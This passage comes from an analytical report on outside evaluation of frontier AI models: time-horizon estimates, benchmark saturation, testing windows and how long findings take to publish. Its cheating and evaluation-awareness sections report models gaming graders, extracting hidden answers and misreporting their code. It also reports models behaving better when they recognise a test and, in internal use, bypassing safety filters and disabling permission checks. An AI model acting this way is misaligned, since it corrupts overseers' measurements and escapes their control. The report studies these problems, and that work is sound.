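In the same analysis, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The better record lowered the estimate because occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower. With little data on long tasks to constrain it, a shallower curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. METR also found that a mistake in its fitting method had made the curves too shallow, and correcting it reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

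By May 2026, METR had stopped giving a single figure for the leading model's time horizon. It reported "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long. METR was right to publish a lower bound, but this left it unable to say how much better the next model was.

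In November, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new suite with much longer, more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information's report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. These figures fit the earlier record. Starting from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February, a doubling time of 3.6 months predicts about 46 hours by September, when GPT-6 Astra came out, though this is only a rough check because the 12-hour estimate is so uncertain. On the previous suite, the doubling time was 4.3 months for models released since 2023 and 2.9 months for those released since 2024. The new figure lies between these, so it is good evidence that the growth has continued but not that it has sped up.

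METR also included work that depends on judgement, and the models did worse there. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did so less well than people. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Press accounts differ on whether borderline counts as a pass, and Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar.

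The difference probably arises because developers can train a model very effectively on problems where a program checks the answer, which include most coding and mathematics. It is harder to train a model to choose a good research direction, because nobody can check the choice quickly. METR's original tasks nearly all have automatic scoring. A horizon of a working week therefore applies to well-specified work with a checkable result, and it probably overstates what the same model can do with a vague assignment. OpenAI found in its own data that its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original suite. When tests include longer tasks, models again fail some of the checkable work, but this doesn't help with hard-to-check work, where Matt Putz of METR expects trends to remain difficult to establish.

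### The growth rate is firmer than the horizons

An error in the horizons doesn't necessarily affect their rate of growth. If horizons grow exponentially, then a model released at date d has

log₂ h = a + d/T

where T is the doubling time. Suppose METR has overestimated how long every task takes people by the same factor. This changes a but leaves T alone. Only an error that affects old and new models differently can change the doubling time.

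*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by changing how the analysis treats the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons were much less stable. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Known problems with the human times also bias horizon estimates in opposite directions. METR averages only the successful attempts, which leaves out people who gave up and makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Including the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis. But the longest times in any set of noisy measurements tend to be overestimates. METR calculated that correcting for this could lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though it was very unsure of the size. Applying only one of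 these corrections could therefore make an estimate less accurate.

If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, so estimates of recent models' horizons would be too low and growth would seem slower than it is. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias without more data from METR.

The choice of tasks matters more than any of these variations in the human times. When METR moved to its January suite, the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty. The growth rate is therefore robust to reanalysis of the same tasks, but it is less certain that a different, equally reasonable set of tasks would give the same rate.

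Nguyen and Fithian also question how much progress a doubling of the horizon represents. They don't dispute the exponential growth, because the horizon calculations don't use release dates. But among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI systems, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Beyond the longest tasks in the old suite, difficulty might again rise slowly with length, or it might rise steeply. Until someone fits the same kind of model to the new suite, nobody will know whether a doubling from 20 hours to 40 represents as much progress as one from 2 hours to 4.

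### Hacking tests and SWE-bench Verified

UK AISI's hacking tests have saturated even faster. Its narrow tasks each test a single skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, and the best models came to solve nearly all of them with a generous token budget. Simulated company networks are harder because an agent has to link many steps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models had compromised the Zero Energy network in every completed run. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, had never done so.

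The attack was easier because UK AISI ran the models without safeguards, nobody defended the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than intended. Even so, the network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, and a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost only $168. The result is strong evidence of ability, but it leaves the institute without a harder network on which these models fail. It can still compare models by how much they spend per success, but that measures their efficiency, not which of them could break into a better-protected network.

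SWE-bench Verified became less useful for other reasons too. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI declared in February 2026 that it had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the software tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Faulty tests limit how high a model can score without having seen the answers. If the tests for 8% of problems (an invented figure) reject every correct solution except the one the original programmer wrote, such a model can score at most about 92%, and a model that scores 95% has probably memorised some answers. Near the top of such a benchmark, a higher score may reflect more exposure to the answers rather than more skill.

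The tests also accept a lot of poor work. In a March 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes*, maintainers, who decide what goes into a software project, reviewed changes that recent AI agents had written and that had passed the benchmark's tests. They would have rejected roughly half. METR doesn't conclude that the agents are incapable of acceptable work, since better elicitation or some human feedback might fix many of the problems. But an evaluator can't treat the pass rate as the share of real programming jobs that an agent would complete.

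### When the treatment of cheating decides the score

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol failed for a different reason. METR had both successes and failures to fit, but couldn't tell which successes were real. It defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids, and it detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

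METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not stated |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and the difference depends entirely on the scoring rule. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that difference equals more than 16 months of progress.

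The case for counting cheats as failures is that the test is supposed to show whether the agent can do the work. A customer who needs a working program gains nothing from an agent that found the answer key. But the rule assumes that a model that cheated couldn't have succeeded honestly. A model that takes any shortcut it sees may also be able to do the task without one, in which case the 11.3-hour figure is too low.

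Counting cheats as successes avoids that mistake and may suit an evaluator who is looking for the worst case. Getting at protected files also takes a kind of skill that evaluators worry about. But the horizon is then based on the length of the original task, so an agent that finds the expected answer in a few minutes would get credit for writing a program that takes a person 20 hours. METR also regards 270 hours as far beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable results.

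Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

Even the 11.3 hours isn't a safe lower bound, because METR could penalise only the cheating it detected. Any cheating it missed counts as a success and raises the estimate. METR considered none of the figures robust, so it relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

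The problem had been smaller a few months earlier. Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* that GPT-5.4's horizon was 5.7 hours under METR's usual rule and 13 hours with cheating allowed. The two figures differ by a factor of 2.3, about the same as METR's ordinary margin of error.

CAISI has found cheating in its own tests of agents. Some models searched the internet for published solutions to hacking challenges, and others crashed a server when the task was to exploit a particular flaw in it. On programming benchmarks, models looked up newer versions of the code that already contained the fix. In each case, the agent could produce the result the scorer checked for without doing the task as intended. Evaluators can block some of these shortcuts, for example by cutting off internet access, but this also removes a tool that real users and attackers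 have.

METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task influence how often a model cheats, and Vaid's experiments with groups of agents showed that one sentence of instructions can have a large effect. A cheating rate, like a score, therefore describes the whole set-up and not just the model.

Reviewers can also miss cheating because they believe the agent's account of its work. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran Claude Fable 5.2 on a benchmark designed to tempt models into cheating. It cheated in about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, and hardly ever cheated in most of the environments. When peralice skimmed the flagged runs, the automatic grader seemed to have made mistakes, because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded legitimate. On closer inspection, peralice found that the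 grader was right, because the code used materially different numbers from those the model had reported.

### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

Fable 5.2 may have cheated less because it is more honest, or because it recognised the temptation as a test. Evaluators call this recognition evaluation awareness, and it was rare until 2025. Apollo Research's Hobbhahn wrote in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet spontaneously mentioned being tested in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases, and gave a later figure of 20.6%.

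The simplest measurement counts how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. Another method is to ask the model. *Do models know when they are being evaluated* ran models through scenarios, then asked questions such as "Is this an evaluation?" and checked the answers, comparing 162 ways of asking. The models picked up on details such as a tool for submitting answers, a user who wrote too formally, and the word "testbed". Asking is easy, but the question itself may suggest the idea, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model was thinking about it during the task.

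In a METR study, Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. According to METR's summary, recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. They often notice that an environment looks fake, or that a task is a honeypot, built to tempt a model into misbehaving.

Developers can also look inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's method, in which an investigator has tools for reading the model's internal activity and a judge model then rates each transcript from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or higher means the investigator's readings link awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, compared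 with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. This method can find recognition that a model never puts into words, but outsiders without access to the internals can't use it. cheema objects that Anthropic's wording leaves the true rate unclear, and that the company gives almost no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour.

Counting remarks in the reasoning is becoming less dependable. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, while an earlier GPT-5.5 checkpoint had done so in 43%, as Forkast reported. The drop could mean that the newer model recognises fewer tests. But the measured share is a product:

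share that mention a test = share that recognise it × share of those that mention it

Apollo would have got exactly these results if both models had recognised half of the tests, with the older one mentioning it in 86% of those cases and the newer one in 32%. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* also casts doubt on whether the lower figure is good news. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about the test environment, which favours the explanation that the newer model recognised the tests as often but mentioned it less.

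Visible reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what a model is doing. UK AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their steps and are getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows. METR found that a little training can increase this control. After it trained four models on small sets of examples in which the reasoning had to follow instructions, their success at controlling their reasoning on unfamiliar tasks, which the training didn't target, rose from 2.9% to a still low 8.8%.

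### What recognition does to findings about behaviour

A model's ability to recognise tests is a bigger problem for tests of propensity than for tests of capability. A model that notices it is in a test can easily behave well until the test ends. In a capability test, it might lower its score by underperforming on purpose, but noticing the test won't enable it to complete a 20-hour task that is beyond its ability.

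Let a be the share of runs in which a model believes it is in a test. The rate of misbehaviour that the evaluator sees is then

observed rate = a × (rate when it believes this) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model recognises 60% of tests, and misbehaves in 5% of the tests it recognises and 30% of those it doesn't. Its observed rate of misbehaviour is 15%, but if it never suspects a test in ordinary use, its real rate is 30%. Knowing how often the model recognises tests isn't enough to correct for this, so cheema's complaint about the missing effect on behaviour is fair. To measure that effect, the evaluator has to change whether the model believes it is being tested and compare how it behaves.

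peralice did this by adding one line to the start of a prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. In an environment where Fable 5.2 had cheated in 34% of runs, the rate fell to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The test covered a single, rather obvious honeypot, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Still, a drop from 34% to 7% is large, and it appeared in the newer model but hardly at all in the older one.

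Tests can also make models look worse than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) describes a study at OpenAI of six models on long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six made the right decision less often in the tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. For instance, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in ordinary work.

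Hsu and Arnesen then changed the instructions. Telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong one lowered the rate. This helps to explain peralice's result, because the added line announced a benchmark and stated that it measured behaviour, which is close to giving away the objective. Both findings suggest that the model's guess about a test's purpose matters more than merely recognising the test. An evaluator therefore can't correct for recognition by assuming that real behaviour is always worse, or always better, than the test showed.

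More realistic tests reduce the problem. Krakovna, Lindner and Ho (2026), in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, set coding tasks for Gemini models inside Google's own alignment research code. The models rarely showed signs of recognising a test. They didn't scheme (covertly pursue goals of their own) unprompted, but they sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage when the prompt encouraged them to act on goals or gave them a hidden one. The lack of unprompted scheming is more believable here than it would be in an obvious honeypot, provided the models weren't recognising the tests without showing it.

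Few outsiders could build such a test, because they don't have a company's internal code. They also lack the private conversations that Williams and colleagues replayed at OpenAI, partly to avoid showing the model that it was being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and internal use among the company's methods, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. Monitoring observes a model doing real work, so the model has less to recognise as staged. An outside evaluator usually has to invent an environment, which models are learning to recognise.

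This makes a fall in observed misbehaviour hard to interpret. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour and would probably also catch something worse. METR wrote that it might become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to evade detection. Fable 5.2 has a very low cheating rate in most of peralice's environments, but it gave false accounts of its own code and cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. That evidence suggests the low rate is at least partly due to the model recognising honeypots.

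## How far behind the models outside findings arrive

Even a sound evaluation describes a model as it was when tested, and a newer model may be in use by the time anyone reads the result. The delay builds up as evaluators get access to the model, build or adapt tests, run them and check the results. If the model is unreleased, the developer usually reviews the text before publication. Others may then cite the finding for years.

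An outside evaluation can go from first access to publication in about two weeks. OpenAI gave METR a first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, on 4 November 2025. METR had preliminary findings ten days later and published on 19 November, even though OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. The work went faster because METR had evaluated GPT-5 three months earlier. METR judged the new model to be a low-risk step from GPT-5, so it could reuse much of its earlier reasoning. A model that differs more from its predecessors needs new tests, which take longer.

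### How long testers get before a release

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the testing windows that companies and evaluators have made public. Its author used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and spot-checked the results, so individual entries could be wrong, but most quote the developer's or evaluator's own document. The last two rows of the table come from METR's summary for Mythos 5.1 and its summary for Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026).

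| Model | Released | Outside evaluator | Testing window |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
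| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. UK AISI's testing periods for the two Opus models fit that complaint. METR's don't show a steady decline. It had only a week with GPT-4.5 in early 2025, and ten business days with each of the September 2026 models. For many other models, nobody has published the length of the testing period, so neither pattern is necessarily typical.

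Some companies report longer access periods. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, recorded the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had before each release. For GPT-5 it was between two and three weeks, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro between three and five, and for xAI's Grok-4 more than five. These figures come largely from the companies, and neither Google nor xAI named its evaluators, so outsiders can't check the figures with them.

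The EU's Code of Practice treats an evaluation window of at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. The AEF-1 standard describes the same period as often necessary for substantially new systems. METR's recent windows were half that length, and UK AISI's window for Opus 4.6 was less than a sixth of it.

Evaluators spend part of any testing window setting up. METR's usual procedure takes one to two weeks, so ten business days leave little time to repair a broken task and none to design a new one. For Opus 5.5, METR ran five tasks. Apollo Research had even less time with Opus 4.6. It received one checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected to need significant time to develop its experiments, and decided not to give a formal assessment. That was better than giving a confident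 verdict based on unsuitable tests, but it left the public without Apollo's judgement of the model.

### From results to publication

The developer usually learns the results before the public does. METR got access to GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before OpenAI released the model. That was late for a finding that required retraining, but early enough for OpenAI to postpone the release. The timetable for o1-preview in 2024 was tighter. METR stopped testing on 9 September, and the model and METR's report both came out on 12 September.

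METR recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026 and published them 47 days later, on 9 November. Anthropic reviewed the text in the meantime, but it also released the model on 9 November, so most of the wait was probably for the launch. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, published on 5 November, had already superseded the observations. It drew on much more internal information, and METR referred readers to it for its broader view. METR had also tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2, not necessarily the version that customers received.

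How much this delay matters depends on the reader. A customer deciding whether to use Mythos 5.2 got METR's findings on the first possible day, but someone who wanted to know what AI could do inside Anthropic in September got them almost seven weeks late.

METR's Frontier Risk Report, a pilot study of four companies, didn't have to wait for a product launch but took longer. The assessment window closed on 16 March 2026, and METR published the report 64 days later, on 19 May. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their non-public information it could use. It then wrote the public report and sent them a courtesy draft a week before publication. This process had no established template. METR's later study at Anthropic ran until late October and came out on 5 November, so negotiations over non-public information don't have to take two months. However,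 that study involved only one company, and Anthropic removed much of the evidence.

Some evaluations appear well after the model's release. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and METR published its report 86 days later. METR has since published its evaluations of GPT-5 and Opus 5.5 on release day, although the Opus 5.5 publication is a short summary of a preliminary evaluation.

Many major releases never get such a report. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a list of its model evaluations with no entry between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in late June 2026. In that time Anthropic released Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The list is incomplete, since it omits the Mythos 5 evaluation of 9 June. METR also measured time horizons for some of the unlisted models and ran the four-company pilot during these months.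 The list gives no reasons for the gaps. A staff shortage is plausible, but METR may also have lacked access or considered other work more useful.

### What a delay costs

If time horizons double every T days, then during a delay of L days they grow by a factor of

2^(L/T)

The most recent estimate of the doubling time, 3.6 months, is about 110 days.

| Delay | Example | Growth in time horizons |
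|---|---|---|
| 15 days | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, first access to publication | 1.1 times |
| 47 days | Mythos 5.2, observations to publication | 1.3 times |
| 64 days | Frontier Risk Report, end of window to publication | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | | 10 times |

When the Frontier Risk Report came out, the trend implied that the best models could complete tasks about 1.5 times as long as the best models could in mid-March. This figure is an average, because progress comes in jumps when companies finish new models. The report also covered the companies' most capable internal models, which may have been ahead of anything on sale in March, so it was probably less out of date as a guide to public models than the factor of 1.5 suggests. Risk doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to task length, but METR told readers that it expected the risk it had studied to grow substantially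 within months.

The delay can also exceed the time between model releases. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) lists Anthropic's releases of Opus 4.7 on 16 April, Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, at intervals of 42, 57 and 60 days. If an evaluator had tested any of the first three on release day and published 64 days later, that model's successor would already have been on sale.

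### Academic research

Academic papers take longer still, and many start with a model that is already old. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the models tested in such papers were behind the best available. They searched a research database and found 112,303 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models. Of these, 18,574 had tested a named model on applied work, such as medicine, law, education or programming. An AI model extracted the details from abstracts and, for about a quarter of the papers, from the full text. The researchers checked some of its judgements against a sample they had coded themselves.

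They measured distance with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single number. The scale sets GPT-5 at 150. A score means little alone, but the difference between two scores shows roughly how far apart two models are. For each paper,

gap = ECI of the best public model at the time of testing − ECI of the best model in the paper

The median gap between a paper's best model and the frontier was 10.45 points, and it grew by 4.07 points a year. The median is about 1.3 times the 7.9-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9), a larger model that the same company released nine months later.

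Much of the 10.45-point gap depends on an assumption about when testing took place. Only 18.4% of the full texts give a testing date. For the other papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was 3.52 points.

One explanation is that the assumed delay of 180 days between testing and publication is too short. A longer delay puts the test date earlier, so the paper's model is compared with an older, weaker frontier and the gap shrinks. With a delay of a year, the overall median falls to 3.83, close to the figure for the dated papers. If that explanation is right, many researchers chose a fairly strong model that aged before the paper was published. But researchers who record the test date may also be more careful to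 choose a recent model, which would make the dated papers unrepresentative. The data don't settle which explanation is right. The gap stayed positive and kept growing under every delay tested, so its existence is much more certain than its size.

Readers are further from the frontier than either median suggests, because both measure the gap at the time of testing. When Gringras and Salahshoor assumed no delay between testing and publication, the median was 14.84 points, which is roughly the gap on the day a paper comes out. The gap keeps growing while people cite the paper. In late 2025 and early 2026, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was still the most common best model in a paper.

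Gringras and Salahshoor divide the problem into time, model tier and unreported settings. Time is the age of the tested model compared with the frontier. Tier lag occurs when researchers test a smaller or cheaper model although a stronger one from the same family is available, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. Among the 4,014 papers where this applied, the median loss was 12.63 points, but this figure depends heavily on the release date used for GPT-4. Most of these papers used GPT-3.5 Turbo when GPT-4 existed, and the two models count as contemporaries only because their recorded dates are 90 days apart, the longest interval the study allowed. Using OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4 makes the interval 91 days and lowers the median to 8.54. The median also doesn't measure how common tier lag is, since it includes only papers that tested a model with a stronger sibling.

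Readers often cannot reconstruct the settings used to test a model. Of the full texts that tested a model capable of reasoning, 21.2% stated whether reasoning was switched on. Of those that tested a model able to use tools, only 5.6% stated whether it had access to any. A reader who knows which model was tested may therefore still not know whether the settings limited its performance.

These omissions matter more because an estimated 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested. In a made-up but realistic case described by Gringras and Salahshoor, a clinical study tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search, and its abstract concludes that language models fail at diagnosis. A newspaper then reports that AI fails at diagnosis. A doctor who reads either the abstract or the article cannot tell that the study tested a small, old model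 with most of its abilities switched off.

Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that findings from older models can still be true. They didn't repeat any of the tests with newer models, and a current model might fail at the same task. If old models were the main source of pessimistic findings, papers with negative conclusions should have larger gaps than papers with positive ones. The study found no such difference (−0.29 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.79 to 0.20).

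As a remedy, they propose a 13-item checklist on which authors would record details such as the exact model, test date, reasoning setting and tools. This wouldn't make research faster, but it would let readers see how old a result was. They also want funders to pay for access to newer models. That would help with tier lag if researchers choose cheaper models to save money, but the study didn't establish that they do.

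### Use inside the company before release

For some risks, even a finding published on release day comes late, because the developer's own staff use the model first. According to the Future of Life Institute, outside testers finished their safety tests of GPT-5 after OpenAI had deployed the model broadly inside the company. In the institute's survey, xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai reported that their outside tests came before broad internal use.

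This internal use is extensive. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions that, before release, the new model helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) cites METR's estimate that AI speeds up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. An unreleased model can therefore help build its successor before any outsider has finished testing the original.

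Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also reports misbehaviour during internal use. In rare cases the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it launched further agents with their permission checks disabled. Anthropic found this in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and thought the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. By the 3/n rule, an outsider would need about 30,000 clean runs to rule out a rate of 0.01%, which is hard to do in ten business days.

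What happens inside a company also depends on its security and monitoring, which a test of the model alone doesn't cover. METR considered all three together in its pilot. It concluded that, in February and March 2026, agents at the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorised deployments, but not the means to make them very hard to stop.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that outside testing should take place during training, because a capable model with bad aims could do damage before release, either in training or in internal tests. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in July 2026, as Axios reported. That month's attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test, supports his argument. Testing during training could also warn a company early enough to restrict a model before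 its staff start relying on it.

But testing during training has drawbacks. Further training can add abilities or change behaviour, so evaluators would have to repeat their tests on later checkpoints, and a reassuring early result would soon be out of date. More outsiders would also need access to a company's most valuable secrets. And a test can be dangerous if the model can escape the test environment. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter isolation and monitoring all help but don't solve the underlying problem of containing something much smarter than its makers.

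### Ways to shorten the delay

With standing access, an evaluator could start testing each new checkpoint as soon as it exists, without negotiating an account and learning a new interface each time. This would most help organisations that now get only a few days for testing. It would not shorten the time between results and publication, which for Mythos 5.2 was several times longer than a typical testing window.

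Automated test suites make testing faster, but even UK AISI's fastest tier of automated tests normally takes one to two weeks, longer than the three working days it had with Opus 4.6. A ready-made suite also covers only the questions its builders anticipated. Apollo lacked the right experiments for Opus 4.6, and METR lacked hard enough tasks for Mythos 5. Evaluators can develop new tests between releases, when there is no deadline, but they would have to make the tasks much harder than current models can handle, or the tasks might be too easy by the time they are ready.

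With periodic assessments of whole companies, as in METR's pilot, a company can't shorten the window by bringing a launch forward. The drawback is that the findings age between assessments. If an evaluator assesses a company every P days and publishes L days after each assessment, the newest published findings are on average

L + P/2

days old. With the pilot's 64 days to publication and an assessment every six months, the average age is about 155 days, in which time horizons would grow 2.7-fold. Just before a new report, the findings would be about 246 days old. Quarterly assessments would cut the average age to about 110 days, or one doubling. At a six-monthly pace, publishing within two weeks would achieve almost the same improvement without any extra assessments.

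Periodic assessment therefore can't replace tests before release. A new model might have a dangerous ability that its predecessors lacked, and the public could be using the model for months before the next report. Testing each release catches more of these cases, while periodic assessment covers what the company does with its models between releases. METR has done both in 2026.

All these arrangements need the developer's cooperation. Chan told Axios that evaluators get short windows and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily. An evaluator can therefore ask for 20 business days but can't delay a release to get them.

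## What an outside evaluator can and cannot conclude

An outside evaluator can't delay a release, but it can publish a conclusion, and readers will rely on the wording. How strong the conclusion can be depends largely on whether the model succeeded or failed at the task.

If an agent completes a task under fair conditions, an evaluator can conclude that it is able to do that task. Conditions are unfair if the answer leaked, the scorer made a mistake, the agent exploited a bug, or the evaluator gave help that no real user would have. Successes need checking too, because according to Charnock and colleagues, the errors that more time and better access reduce include overestimates of dangerous abilities. A reviewer can check a success by reading the transcript to see how the agent completed the task.

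A failure shows only that one combination of prompt, scaffold and budget did not succeed. The transcript may reveal why that run failed, but nobody can read the transcripts of runs that nobody tried. If f is the score as a function of the set-up, a model's capability is the maximum of f, and for any set-up x that an evaluator tests,

f(x) ≤ maximum of f

Every score is a lower bound on a model's capability, unless chance or unfair successes inflated it. To establish an upper bound, the evaluator has to argue that no untested set-up would produce a higher score.

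### What it takes to rule an ability out

To conclude that a model can't do some dangerous kind of work, an evaluator needs an argument like this:

1. The agent failed the test tasks.
2. The evaluator's elicitation brought the model close to its best performance.
3. The test tasks are representative of the dangerous work, or easier than it.
4. The model did not underperform on purpose.
5. The tested model is the same as the one in use.
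6. Therefore the model in use can't do the dangerous work.

Only the first line is an observation. The next four are premises that need evidence of their own.

An evaluator has evidence of good elicitation when attempts to raise the score fail, for example when a larger token budget no longer increases success, a scaffold with different tools does no better, and a little fine-tuning on solved examples adds almost nothing. Reading the failed runs also helps, because spurious failures mean the evaluator stopped looking for better methods too early. The developer has usually worked with the model longer than anyone else, so its statement that it knows no better method is useful evidence, even if an outsider can't check it.

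Specialists can judge how closely the test tasks resemble the real work. The argument that an agent can't carry out an attack is safer if the agent fails at easier tasks. If every route to the attack goes through one step and the agent can't manage that step, it can't manage the attack. The weak point is the assumption that the specialists know every route, since a capable agent may find one they overlooked.

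Deliberate underperformance might show in the model's raw reasoning, or as a score well below what its training compute and other results would predict. Evaluators can check their methods more directly on password-locked models, which are trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If an evaluator's procedure recovered the hidden ability in 18 of 20 such models (an invented result), the evaluator would have a rough measure of how often it would catch a model deliberately underperforming. However, a model that underperforms deliberately may hide the ability better than a password-locked one.

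An outside evaluator mostly has to take the developer's word that the model tested is the one in use, though the evaluator can check by retesting the final checkpoint or comparing saved replies. Later training may add abilities, so a careful evaluator either names the checkpoint tested or includes a margin for improvement in the conclusion.

If an agent attempts 40 hard tasks once each and solves none, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or 7.2%.

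| Statement | Does 0 of 40 support it? |
|---|---|
| This agent failed each of these 40 tasks once. | Yes |
| In this set-up, the agent would succeed in at most about 7% of attempts at such tasks. | Yes, if the 40 are a random sample of such tasks |
| In this set-up, it did worse than an agent that solved 12 of the 40. | Yes |
| The model can't do such tasks. | Only if all four premises hold, and then only up to the 7% |
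| Someone who tries each task 20 times will get nowhere. | No |
| The model's successor will fail too. | No |
| The model is safe to release. | No, because the test covers one kind of ability |

If the agent had a 7.2% chance of success on each task, it would have a 78% chance of solving a given task at least once in 20 attempts, which explains the row about 20 attempts. If the agent had solved even one task fairly, that would have shown that the model can do such work, although one success in 40 is compatible with a success rate as low as 0.13%.

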